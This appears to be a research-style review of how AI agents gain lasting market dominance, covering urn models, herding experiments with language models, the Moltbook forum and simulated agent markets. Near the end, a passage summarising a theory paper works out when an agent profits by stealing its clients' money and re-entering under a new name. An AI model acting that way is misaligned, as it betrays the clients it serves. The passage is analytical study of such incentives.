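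The reason is that a small lead grows slowly when g is close to 1. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) gives an equation for the typical path of the share, which implies that each doubling of the total number of jobs multiplies a small lead by about 2^(g−1). With g = 2, a lead of 51 to 49 becomes 52 to 48 after one doubling. With g = 1.1, the same change takes ten doublings, which means the total must grow about a thousandfold.

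Drinea and colleagues also suggest a quick way to estimate how many jobs the loser will ever get. Suppose B has 100 jobs when A has 200. With g = 2, B's total levels off at about 200, so it wins only about 100 more jobs, however long the market lasts. Their exact calculation gives B an average of 201 by the time there are a million jobs. With g = 1.5, B levels off at about 1,165. With g = 1.1, I get about 55 trillion from the same formula.

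That would be a monopoly in theory only.

Oliveira proved that a clear leader can take a long time to emerge but is then very hard to dislodge. If both agents start from scratch, the chance that the eventual loser still holds, say, 40 percent of the jobs after n jobs shrinks only in proportion to n^(1−g). Ten times as many jobs cut that chance by 90 percent when g = 2, but by only about 20 percent when g = 1.1. Once the agents have done many jobs, though, one that has done 52 percent of them will almost certainly never fall back to 51.

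The lead needed to decide the contest depends on how many jobs came before it. *A Scaling Result for Explosive Processes* (Mitzenmacher, Oliveira and Spencer, 2003) gives a formula for the odds. With g = 2, an agent that leads by 104 jobs to 96, a 52 percent share, has about an 84 percent chance of the eventual monopoly. After 20,000 jobs, a lead of 10,041 to 9,959, or 50.2 percent, gives the same odds, and a 52 percent share makes the result practically certain.

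### When newcomers keep arriving

The urns above have a fixed set of competitors. In 1955 Herbert Simon described a process in which new ones keep arriving, such as the words in a growing text. The next word is new with a fixed probability. Otherwise it repeats an earlier word, chosen with probability proportional to how often that word has already appeared. In the 1970s Derek de Solla Price used a similar model for scientific citations. The probability that a new paper cites an older one is proportional to the older paper's citations plus one, so uncited papers can also be cited. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed nearly the same rule for networks in 1999 and called it preferential attachment.

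These models produce a few very large competitors and many small ones. In the Barabási-Albert model, nodes with ten times as many links are about a thousand times rarer. A node that joined when the network was a hundredth of its present size has, on average, ten times as many links as one that has just joined. But the network has grown a hundredfold since then, so the older node's share of all links has fallen to a tenth of what it was. With feedback at g = 1 and steady entry, an early leader can stay far ahead of the typical newcomer and still lose most of its market share.

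Real networks favour early arrivals less than the model predicts. Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, reports that older nodes tend to have more links, but the correlation isn't strong and most new links don't necessarily go to old nodes. Measured values of g are about 1.25 for citations to papers and patents, and 0.8 to 0.9 for networks of film actors and scientific co-authors. A value of 1.25 should eventually produce a single winner, yet no paper collects nearly all citations. One likely reason is that a paper's power to attract citations falls roughly as the inverse square of its age. Another is that the approach to monopoly is extremely slow when g is only slightly above 1.

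Latecomers can also overtake earlier entrants if they are better. *First to Market is not Everything* (2007) analyses preferential attachment among nodes that differ in fitness, a fixed number that multiplies a node's power to attract links. Depending on how fitness varies among newcomers, either fitter nodes grow faster or a constant fraction of all links keeps moving to ever fitter nodes as they arrive. The second case seems at least as relevant to AI agents as a race between two fixed competitors, because each generation of models tends to be better than the last.

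### Joining learning to selection

So far g has been a given number. For agents that learn, it can come from two separate sources. Suppose an agent's skill grows in proportion to its wins raised to a power b, and clients choose agents with a chance proportional to skill raised to a power s. An agent's chance of winning is then proportional to (wins^b)^s, so

g = b × s

Here b measures how much experience improves skill, and s measures how strongly clients favour the more skilled agent. If A is 10 percent more skilled than B, it is 1.21 times as likely as B to get the job when s = 2 and 1.61 times as likely when s = 5.

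If b = 0.3, doubling an agent's experience raises its skill by 23 percent. With s = 2, g is 0.6 and the shares of equal agents even out. With s = 5, g is 1.5 and one agent eventually gets every further job. The agents learn equally well in both cases, and only the clients' selectivity, s, differs. The dividing line is s = 1/b, or about 3.3.

With the power of 0.23 from the early *EdgeBench* scores, the dividing line is s = 4.3. Between hours 6 and 12 the power was only about 0.09, which raises the line to about 11. As agents run out of easy things to learn, clients must be much choosier to keep the loop going. If skill has a ceiling, equal agents will eventually even out whatever the value of s, but this could take a very long time. With s = 5, an agent with half the leader's skill gets only one job in 33, and it can catch up only through those jobs.

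Clients may also favour an experienced agent for its track record alone. If the chance of winning is proportional to skill^s × wins^r, then g = b × s + r. With b = 0.3, s = 2 and r = 0.5, g is 1.1, which is enough to produce a monopoly, though neither learning (0.6) nor reputation (0.5) would do so alone.

All this is an illustration and not a forecast, because it leaves out a good deal:

- Agents never forget. If they did, recent jobs would count for more than old ones, and the shares would not settle as they do in an urn.
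- Nobody new enters, so a latecomer with a better model can't upset the result.
- No agent has a limit on how much work it can take. The cap of three jobs in the simulation by Chiu and colleagues would rule out a monopoly at any g.
- Agents don't copy one another. Copying would give B some of A's experience, much like the extra balls in Friedman's urn.

The model also keeps b and s constant and assumes that every job teaches the same amount. Most of these omissions make dominance look easier than it is. An important exception is the omission of reinvesting earnings in extra practice, which makes dominance look harder.

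### Telling feedback from quality

An agent may hold most of the work on a platform because it is better than the others, even if its past success did nothing to attract new work. Golosovsky compares a model in which existing links attract new ones with a model in which every node has a fixed fitness and its existing links have no effect. Under very general conditions, both lead to the same growth equation. In the second model, nodes with many links keep gaining more because they are fitter, so past success predicts future success without causing it.

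The match is exact for the Pólya urn. Suppose clients ignore past jobs, and A wins each new job with a fixed probability p that reflects its quality, where p is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The chance that A wins the first two jobs and loses the third is the average of p²(1 − p), which is 1/12, the same as the urn's chance of red, red, black. The two processes agree for every other sequence as well, as Franchini notes, so a complete record of who won each job, however long, can't show which process produced it.

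Differences in time on the market can also skew totals. If five equally good agents joined 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1 months ago and each wins ten jobs a month, the oldest has done 52 percent of all jobs and the Gini coefficient is 0.48, even without feedback. This case is easy to detect because all five won the same number of jobs last month.

*The Evolutions of the Rich get Richer and the Fit get Richer* (2017) estimates feedback and quality together for authors in a management journal, using the way their network grew. It models an author's power to attract new links as a function of the author's current links multiplied by a fixed personal fitness. The assumption that fitness stays fixed is doubtful for AI agents that learn, since their quality may itself result from the jobs they won earlier.

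An experiment can give a clearer answer. One could give extra early jobs to randomly chosen agents and check whether they are still ahead months later. One could also run the same market several times from the same start, as the Music Lab experiment did with songs. Roughly the same agents should win every time if quality decides, but the winners would differ from run to run if the market behaves like an urn model.

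## What happens when agents follow each other's choices

Clients who can't easily judge an agent's quality may pick whichever agent others have picked. Researchers have tested how much this copying can help an early favourite by running the same market many times from the same starting point. In these experiments, early luck affected which options won. Groups of people mostly drifted back towards the better options, but groups of AI models often did not. The more capable models copied less.

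### Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran an online music market with 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. A fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their downloads showed how much each song appealed to people who chose alone. The researchers divided everyone else at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. Download counts in each world started at zero, and people could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

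The researchers did this twice, first with the songs in random order and then with the most downloaded songs at the top. Both times, the songs' popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose alone, and their market shares differed between worlds by more than chance would explain. Both effects were stronger when songs were ranked by popularity. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

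### False rankings and early gifts

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants that used false download counts. After a start-up period, the researchers reversed the popularity ranking in two worlds, so the most popular song dropped to the bottom of the list and was shown with the least popular song's count. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

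In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues used real websites to test the effect of a head start. They randomly gave zero, one or four donations to projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that had none yet. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reports that projects given four donations went on to collect 8.16 times as many as projects given none. But they collected only 1.91 times as many as projects given one, a difference that could be due to chance, and the initial donations made no detectable difference to how many projects reached their funding goal. On a product review site, reviews that started with four positive ratings gained 1.19 times as many further positive ratings as reviews that started with none, and slightly fewer than reviews that started with one.

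The first donation seems to have mattered much more than the next three. If a fourfold lead brings in 1.91 times as many donations, g in the urn models would be about 0.5. This estimate is rough because the data are noisy, but it is well below the threshold for a monopoly.

### When a crowd corrects itself

According to Van de Rijt, an inferior option keeps its lead only if its share of new choices is at least as large as its share of past ones. Suppose 15 percent of people would prefer option A to option B if they decided alone, but by chance 95 percent of the first choosers pick A. If later choosers give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55 percent of them pick A. That is still a majority, but it lowers A's overall share. The next choosers therefore see a weaker signal in A's favour, and B eventually overtakes A.

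Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s fit this pattern. People heard several others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and 37 percent then gave the wrong answer too. When just one of the others gave the right answer, only 9 percent gave the wrong one.

In Music Lab, downloads also moved closer to independent choices over time. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the ranking by people who had chosen alone. The correlation was higher for the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. With songs in random order, it rose from 0.63 to 0.78 on average, close to the 0.79 expected if nobody had looked at the counts. With songs in order of popularity, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with an expected 0.75, so some of the distortion remained. In the one exception, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere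 stayed ahead of the song that came first in every other world.

In the experiment with false rankings, the worse song gained from the swap in 20 of 24 pairs, and in all 20 its advantage then shrank. Among later participants, the original top song had already regained its lead over the original bottom song, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. These experiments stopped before the process had finished, so van de Rijt ran a longer one. In seven choices between two options, he made the less-liked one look popular, but the better-liked one took a lasting lead every time.

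How long this takes depends on how closely people follow the crowd. In the example above, let w be the weight people give to the crowd and 1 − w the weight they give to their own taste. The gap between A's share and its natural 15 percent shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1−w), where n is the total number of choices. If A starts with 19 of the first 20 choices, B overtakes it after about 100 choices when w = 0.5, but only after about 78,000 when w = 0.9. With w = 0.9, an experiment with a few thousand choices would end with A still ahead, even though A's share had been falling throughout.

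Van de Rijt limits this argument to settings where popularity doesn't make an option more valuable and people can easily find the unpopular ones. A job platform may meet neither condition, because Agent A may get better with each job and clients may see only the top ten agents listed.

### The same experiment with AI agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated Music Lab with AI models in place of people. The researchers created 48 new songs with an AI music generator to reduce the risk that a model already knew them. They showed the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It looked through the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which, if any, to recommend to others.

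For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose alone and 720 more took turns in each of 16 separate worlds, for a total of 168,480 agents. In all 16 worlds, agents saw how many recommendations each song already had. The songs were in random order in the eight worlds with weak influence, and the most recommended songs came first in the eight with strong influence.

To measure how far copying had shifted the outcome, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

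D = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in a world with influence and qᵢ is its share among agents that chose alone. D is 0 if the two sets of shares are the same. Across the models it averaged about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The average under strong influence was 1.19. With natural logarithms, that is as big a shift as if agents recommended only songs that normally get 30 percent of the recommendations and ignored all the others.

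Under strong influence, OpenAI's GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B more than eight times as much. Models that reason before they answer generally did better than those that don't. Strong influence raised inequality in recommendations, measured by the Gini coefficient, by 0.31 among people, 0.19 among reasoning models and 0.44 among the other models. The smaller rise among reasoning models doesn't necessarily show that they copy less than people, because their recommendations were already much more unequal when they chose alone, with a coefficient of 0.53 compared with 0.19 for people.

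The winning songs also changed from world to world. Because the worlds differed only by chance, this is the best evidence of path dependence here. Under weak influence, all 13 models were less predictable than people. Under strong influence, ten were still less predictable, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable.

The comparison with people is loose, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. The agents read lyrics instead of listening to music, and they recommended songs to others instead of downloading them for themselves. Recommending a popular song to strangers may be sensible, so some of this copying may not be a mistake. People also strongly favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most models did not. Part of the human response to a popularity-ordered list may therefore be a response to position, which would make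 people look more prone to copying than they are. The comparison under weak influence avoids this problem and shows a larger gap between models and people.

### What the first 30 agents decided

Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether a song's final popularity depended more on its appeal, measured by its share among agents that chose alone, or on the choices of the first 30 agents, about 4 percent of each world. The table shows how closely songs' appeal matched their shares in the influence worlds, and how closely the first 30 agents' choices matched those of later agents. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

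| | Appeal, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average) | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The first 30 agents were the better predictor for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, and a song's appeal hardly mattered.

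These correlations somewhat overstate the first movers' influence. Copies of one model have similar preferences, so early and late agents would agree to some extent even if none of them saw the counts. The human figure of 0.32 is low partly because of noise, since the first 30 people in a world made only about 35 downloads in total, spread over 48 songs, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. Still, similar preferences can't explain why, among the models that don't reason, early choices predicted the result so much better than appeal did.

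### Self-correction and more capable models

Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each world, as van de Rijt had done, and found no consistent correction in the AI crowds. Some worlds moved towards the more appealing songs and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The AI worlds may have been too short to show a slow correction, although nearly all the Music Lab worlds showed a correction with about as many participants.

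More capable models copied less. The researchers measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, reasoning and other skills. The rank correlation between a model's score and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the high scorers were reasoning models, so it is hard to separate general capability from reasoning. The small reasoning model GPT-5 nano diverged about as much as models that don't reason. Models newer than these 13 may well copy less on a task this simple. Hashemi and colleagues expect that too, but warn that harder tasks, direct communication and rewards for agreement could increase copying again.

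Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four also helped, reducing average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75. Sampling the models' answers less randomly did not help.

### From songs to hired agents

In these experiments, AI agents chose among songs, and the songs gained the advantage. The results apply most directly to AI agents that act as clients, such as one that hires other agents to do parts of a job. If such a client sees how many jobs each candidate has done, it may favour the one that has done the most for that reason alone. In the earlier formula g = b × s + r, this would raise r, the pull of an agent's track record, and could push g above 1 even if agents learn slowly.

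An agent can improve with each job, whereas a song stays the same however many agents recommend it. If clients hire agent A over a better agent B because A has done more jobs, A may become the better agent before they notice the mistake, and they would then have no reason to switch to B. Music Lab can't show this because its measure of quality was fixed from the start.

Other differences make an early lead weaker on a job platform than in a list of songs. A client finds out when a job goes badly and can leave a poor rating, whereas the song counts could only go up. A may be fully booked, while a song can collect any number of recommendations. B can also lower its price. Clients would run on different models, whereas each crowd in the experiment was copies of one model. Different models might make different mistakes, which would partly cancel out.

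### Moltbook

On Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, AI agents post, comment and vote while humans watch, so the agents themselves compete for attention. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers the forum's first 12 days, from 28 January to 8 February 2026, with data that include 20,040 posts and 15,083 active accounts. Attention was far more concentrated than activity, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes received and 0.601 for posts written.

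Accounts that started posting earlier also received far more upvotes. Price and colleagues divided the accounts into four equal groups by the date of their first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per account, the second 33, the third 16 and the last 1.9. A few accounts heavily influence these averages, because the top 1 percent received 97 percent of all upvotes. The median account received 21 upvotes in the earliest group and 1 in the last.

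Cumulative advantage could explain this, but Price and colleagues point out several other possible causes. Early accounts had more time to collect votes. The earliest arrivals stayed active for 85 hours on average and the latest for 0.7 hours, partly because the data end on day 12. The gap in medians could therefore disappear if one compared upvotes per active hour. Early accounts may also have had more skilled owners, promotion from the platform during its launch, or fewer competitors. Humans may have run some of these accounts, since the platform did little or nothing at the time to check.

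The vote counts are also doubtful. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days, including the 12 days covered by the earlier study. The most popular post in their data has 7,858 upvotes, compared with 886,840 in the earlier study. All their posts together have about 3.2 million upvotes, fewer than the roughly 4.3 million that Price and colleagues counted for the earliest quarter of accounts alone. Either Moltbook deleted votes or posts between the two collections, or one of the counts is wrong.

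The other studies also find strong concentration, though the degree depends on what they measure. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compares the reply network from a 2 February snapshot with human social networks.

| Study | Measure | Concentration |
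|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | Upvotes received | Top 1 percent have 97 percent |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Upvotes received | Top 1 percent have 43.5 percent |
| Hou and Ji | Incoming interactions | Top 10 percent have nearly half |
| Holtz | Posts and comments written | Gini coefficient of 0.839 |

Hou and Ji's result is much less extreme than the upvote figures. It may be a better guide to how agents distribute their attention, because it doesn't depend on the disputed vote counts. But much of the commenting was automatic. Holtz found that 34.1 percent of messages were exact duplicates of others and the median first comment arrived 24 seconds after the post.

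Zerhoudi and colleagues trace much of this behaviour to an instruction file that agents typically downloaded from Moltbook every half hour. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until Moltbook made upvoting an explicit step in the file. Who gets upvotes may therefore depend as much on Moltbook's instructions as on any tendency of agents to follow each other.

There is some evidence of feedback. A post's upvotes correlated moderately with its number of comments (0.32) but hardly at all with its length (0.06). Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that early upvotes move a post higher in the feed, which brings comments and then more upvotes. An author's karma, the site's reputation score, was the best predictor of whether a post got any response.

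But some of the leaders did not reach their position through activity. The account with the most karma had 235,000 points from only four posts. If each upvote is worth one point, four posts that each matched the highest upvote count in the dataset would have earned only about 31,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the karma came from outside normal participation, though the points might also be left over from the huge vote totals in the earlier data.

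A randomised test like the one on Kickstarter could settle whether early attention on Moltbook brings more attention, but it would not show whether attention makes an agent better at anything. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agents kept no memory between sessions, so even the most popular account could not learn from its head start.

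## What happens when agents compete for money and work

Unlike upvotes on Moltbook, fees are money that Agent A can spend on extra practice, on running more copies of itself, or on bidding below cost to win the next job. Reinvestment can turn a small advantage into dominance even if the agent never gets better. How dominant an agent becomes seems to depend mostly on the market. In a betting pool where agents could stake all their money in every round, the best-informed agent ended up with nearly all the money. In simulated markets with limited stock, capped workloads or many types of job, some agents pulled ahead but none took over. We can learn little from these experiments about the effect of memory, because hardly any of them varied it.

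### How reinvestment works

Suppose A and B start with equal savings and reinvest all their money every month. A earns 10 percent a month and B earns 8 percent. The ratio of A's money to B's then doubles about every 38 months, even though neither rate of return changes. This is the case p = 1 with unequal speeds in the earlier growth equation.

This can continue only if A's last dollar earns as much as its first. That is doubtful, because A's second hundred practice attempts will probably teach it less than its first hundred, and it can only do jobs that clients have posted.

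In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) deliberately built reinvestment into a system of agents that share one frozen language model and differ only in their written instructions, bids and wealth. At each step of a task, the highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward. The system makes slightly altered copies of rich agents and deletes bankrupt ones. An agent's bid never changes, so wealth helps it survive and be copied but doesn't let it bid more. The system sets a newcomer's bid slightly above those of its first rivals, which guarantees the newcomer one chance to act.

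On a set of mathematics problems, one such population improved from 15.9 percent correct to 57.0 percent in its best run. Its average across runs was 43.9 percent, below the 51.9 percent that a single unrestricted agent scores on the same model. The experiment shows that selection by wealth can improve a group's instructions, but it wasn't designed to test whether one agent can take over.

### A law for betting pools

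In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested a much simpler case of reinvestment with agents that all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent received a signal about a random outcome and divided its money among bets on the possible outcomes. Agents that had bet on the actual outcome split the whole pool in proportion to their bets on it.

Let f_A(x) and f_B(x) be the fractions of their money that A and B put on outcome x, and let M(x) be the fraction of the whole pool on x. If x occurs, A's wealth is multiplied by f_A(x)/M(x) and B's by f_B(x)/M(x). M(x) cancels out when we compare the two, so the ratio of A's wealth to B's is multiplied by f_A(x)/f_B(x), and the other bettors don't affect it.

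Suppose each agent bets in proportion to the probabilities it works out from its signal, and those probabilities are accurate. The information in A's signal, I_A, is then the average of ln(f_A(x)/q(x)), where q(x) is the probability of x for someone with no signal. Let G_A be the average growth per round in the logarithm of A's wealth. Taking logarithms of the ratio above and averaging gives

G_A − G_B = I_A − I_B

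The difference in how fast agents' wealth grows equals the difference in their information. This extends John Kelly's 1956 result that a gambler's wealth can grow at a rate equal to the information in his tips.

Information calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A sensor that always shows the correct result of a coin toss provides ln 2, or 0.693 nats. One that is wrong 10 percent of the time provides 0.368 nats, and one that is wrong 25 percent of the time provides 0.131. If A has the perfect sensor and B has the one that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the gap is 0.325 nats per round. If they start equal, A's expected odds reach 99 to 1 when 0.325 × t = ln 99, or after about 14 rounds. With a gap of only 0.01 nats, this would take about 460 rounds.

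A's lead grows by 11 percent in each round that B's sensor is right, because A had all its money on the correct side and B had 90 percent, but it grows tenfold when B's sensor is wrong. B's sensor has a 23 percent chance of making no mistake in 14 rounds, in which case A is ahead by only 4.4 to 1.

Qian checked the law by asking agents to state their probabilities and calculating what bets in those proportions would earn. The two sides of the equation never differed by more than 0.046 nats, just within the 0.05 limit Qian had set in advance. But the law has to hold for any agent that works out the probabilities correctly, so the test mainly confirms that Opus 4.8 can do this for simple signals.

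### The live market

Qian then let three agents with these sensors bet against each other for 40 rounds, and ran this market five times. The agent with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9 percent of the money in every run. The other two finished in the expected order in four runs and tied at zero in the fifth. This fits the law, under which the winner's expected lead over the second agent is about 440,000 to 1 after 40 rounds.

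These agents differed only in how accurate their signals about the outcome were. Besides its signal, each agent saw only its own wealth and the previous round's odds, so it had almost no experience to draw on. The market therefore shows what a permanent information advantage can do, but not whether memory can create one.

If A's advantage came from memory, it might fade as B learned. Suppose the gap starts at 0.325 nats and shrinks by 10 percent each round. The gaps then add up to 3.25 nats, and A's lead levels off at about 26 to 1, or 96 percent of the money. If the gap shrinks by 25 percent each round, A ends with about 79 percent. A can therefore keep a permanent lead in money from knowing more at the start, even after B has caught up.

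### Why identical agents ended unequal

In another market, two clones received the same signal, so the law predicts they will end with equal wealth. They did in two runs, but in two others they finished 75 to 25 and 62.5 to 37.5. Qian couldn't score the fifth run because in one round nobody had bet on the outcome that occurred.

Qian's explanation is that a model's answers vary randomly even when its inputs are identical, and that these agents bet everything at once instead of spreading their money. A single round in which the clones bet differently could therefore move a lot of money. Qian describes the unlucky clone as eliminated, but its final share was still a quarter or more. It never caught up because clones with equal information don't tend to gain on each other, so an accidental lead stays roughly the same size.

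The clones differed only in luck, which produced a lasting lead that did not keep growing, much like the early draws in a Pólya urn. Luck also determined some results in Qian's second experiment, where whole populations switched abruptly from one state to another.

### Shops with limited stock

In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents, each using a different language model, ran competing shops. In each of six steps, the agents bid for limited stock, set their prices and wrote a slogan. Each buyer noticed only some of the shops, depending partly on their slogans, and bought from the cheapest of these. The researchers ran this market ten times.

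The Gini coefficient for wealth rose from 0.07 to 0.21, and the top four agents' share rose from 23 to 33 percent. The HHI stayed between about 0.08 and 0.10, or 800 to 1,000 on the 10,000-point scale, which US antitrust agencies would not consider even moderately concentrated. About 60 percent of the agents had become inactive by the end, but the ranking kept changing.

Because the agents started with equal funds, their final wealth looks more equal than their profits. They began with 22,500 each, or 450,000 in total, and their combined profits averaged about 119,000. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash made more than half of that profit. The models' average profits have a Gini coefficient of about 0.68. If every model kept earning at the same rate, wealth inequality would slowly rise towards that figure, even though no model's earnings advantage was growing.

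Zheng and colleagues argue that the gap reinforces itself, because early sales pay for later bids while early failures leave an agent short of money. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of early sales from lasting differences in ability. At the start, the agents together had enough money to buy all the stock on offer one and a half times over at the minimum price, so a general shortage of cash can't explain why some bought so little at first. One model never submitted a valid bid. A fairer test of reinvestment would assign extra starting money at random, as the Kickstarter experiment did with donations. *Market-Bench* varied capability, and all its agents saw the same kind of market history, so it can't show what memory adds.

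Six steps may also be too few. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a simulated town where wealth rankings looked nearly fixed after two weeks. The rank correlation between starting and final wealth was 0.964, and only 21 percent of agents had moved to a different fifth of the ranking, compared with 80 percent under random shuffling. But in a 26-week run, inequality rose slightly for two weeks, fell sharply until about week 10 and then levelled off, so the trend in the first two weeks was the opposite of the longer-term one.

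### Ratings that forget and training that slows down

Agents on AI-Work, the job platform simulated by Chiu and colleagues, can't spend their earnings on anything, so they can't reinvest money. But they can invest time by giving up a round of bidding to train.

A rating in AI-Work depends on two running totals, r for good evidence and s for bad evidence. After a job with a score of y between 0 and 1, the platform updates them as follows:

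r ← λ·r + y

s ← λ·s + (1 − y)

The rating is (r + a)/(r + s + 1), where a is the default for that type of job. Because λ is below 1, old scores count for less as new ones arrive. In the markets with random agents, λ was 0.85, so a rating never reflected more than about 6.7 jobs' worth of evidence. In most experiments with language models, λ was 0.5, which lowered the limit to two jobs. An agent that has done a hundred good jobs is therefore rated hardly any higher than one that has done ten.

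Newcomers get more help in the simulation than in the first example of A and B. That example kept the default score at 0.5, which forced B to bid 45 percent of A's price. In the simulation, the default follows the average of recent scores on that type of job. If everyone has been scoring 0.9, B also starts at 0.9 and needs no discount.

Training has diminishing returns. Each session closes a tenth of the gap between an agent's skill and the maximum of 1, so an agent that starts at 0.4 has a skill of 1 − 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ after n sessions. After ten sessions it has reached 0.79, while an untrained rival is still at 0.40. If both then train 20 more times, they end up at 0.97 and 0.93.

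The learning rules favour agents that fail to win work. An agent that completes a job has only a 10 percent chance of improving its skill, while one that bids and wins nothing gets a full training session. So an agent with three jobs in a round learns less, on average, than an agent with none. The losing agent also gets a published test score, which can raise its rating. Chiu and colleagues intend this to represent feedback from failed bids, but it reverses the loop in which winning work makes an agent better. If no agent comes to dominate this market, these rules may be the reason.

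### Many jobs at once

A human freelancer can usually do only one job at a time, but an AI agent can run many copies of itself. Chiu and colleagues tested the effect of this by raising the number of jobs an agent could take per round from one to eight. Inequality rose sharply when there were few types of job, because the top-rated agents could take nearly every job they were able to win. It rose much less when there were many types, because each type has its own ratings and different agents can lead in each.

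This also helps explain the earlier finding that the Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.24 as the number of job types grew. Because those agents acted at random, the fall reflects luck and the platform's rules, not good strategy. Language models show a similar pattern over a narrower range. With 64 agents, increasing the number of job types from 4 to 16 lowered the coefficient from 0.66 to 0.57.

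Capability also affected earnings. In markets where all the language-model agents used GPT-5, those prompted to assess themselves, study their rivals and plan ahead each took 14.3 percent of the earnings, compared with 9.7 percent for those prompted only to reason step by step. When different models competed, the winner trained in 2.9 percent of rounds. It won mainly on price, which paid off better than investing in skill, and its winning bids averaged 55 percent of the client's budget.

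### Rivals that also learn fast

An agent that profits from learning quickly may lose its advantage once it meets another fast learner. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied two sellers of the same product, where the cheaper one gets all the customers. Pricing algorithms that learn only from their own profits typically needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle when they played each other. Language models adapted sooner and made money by undercutting these algorithms. But most of this advantage disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's price to work out what they would have earned at every other price.

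The form of an agent's memory also affected the outcome. When language models competed with each other, those that saw raw price histories and set a new price every round could keep prices well above cost. Prices moved towards cost when the models instead saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally revised the probabilities of choosing different prices. Bichler and colleagues changed several features at once, so it isn't clear how much of the difference was due to memory. They also varied the form of memory, not the amount of experience it held. High prices can benefit both sellers, so agents can profit from memory without either dominating.

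### Reputations that an agent can abandon

A leading agent may prefer to exploit its reputation by stealing from its clients. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as capital with two parts, an average score and the length of the record behind it, which both bring in more business. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes its clients' money and starts again, perhaps under a new name. A better reputation makes honesty more valuable but also increases the amount the agent can steal.

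Suppose an agent earns 5 percent of the money it handles each period and could steal 50 percent. Theft would bring in ten periods' fees at once. If we ignore the cost of doing the work, the cost of a new identity and the preference for earlier income, theft is profitable whenever the agent can rebuild its business in fewer than nine periods.

Where agents can easily get new identities and ratings recover quickly, a high rating does little to protect clients, but newcomers can also build one fast. Ratings that take years to build give leaders more to lose by cheating, but they also make it harder for newcomers to catch up. An agent that changes its name may lose its reputation but not its skill, because it can keep its notes. Gatta and colleagues derive their results from theory, using agents that choose how much effort to make but don't learn from experience.

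### Why the markets gave different results

The table compares the experiments that reported how money or work ended up divided.

| Market | What earnings buy | Main limit on one agent | What differed between agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian, three sensors | Larger bets | None | Information | Winner has at least 99.9 percent |
| Qian, clones | Larger bets | None | Luck | Between 50–50 and 75–25 |
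| Zheng and colleagues | More stock | Stock and buyers' attention | Capability | Top four have 33 percent |
| Chiu and colleagues, language models | Nothing | Three jobs per round | Capability | Leader has 15 percent |
| Chiu and colleagues, random agents | Nothing | Jobs per round | Luck | Gini from 0.24 to 0.70 |

In the betting pool, every gain is another agent's loss, a big stake earns the same return as a small one, and an agent that loses everything can't rejoin. *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource* (2026) analyses a similar contest over a fixed total. In that contest, inequality among the remaining agents stays constant in the long run, but the overall Gini coefficient approaches 1 because more and more agents have nothing. Competition for paid work is less extreme, since one agent can win a job without taking another's savings.

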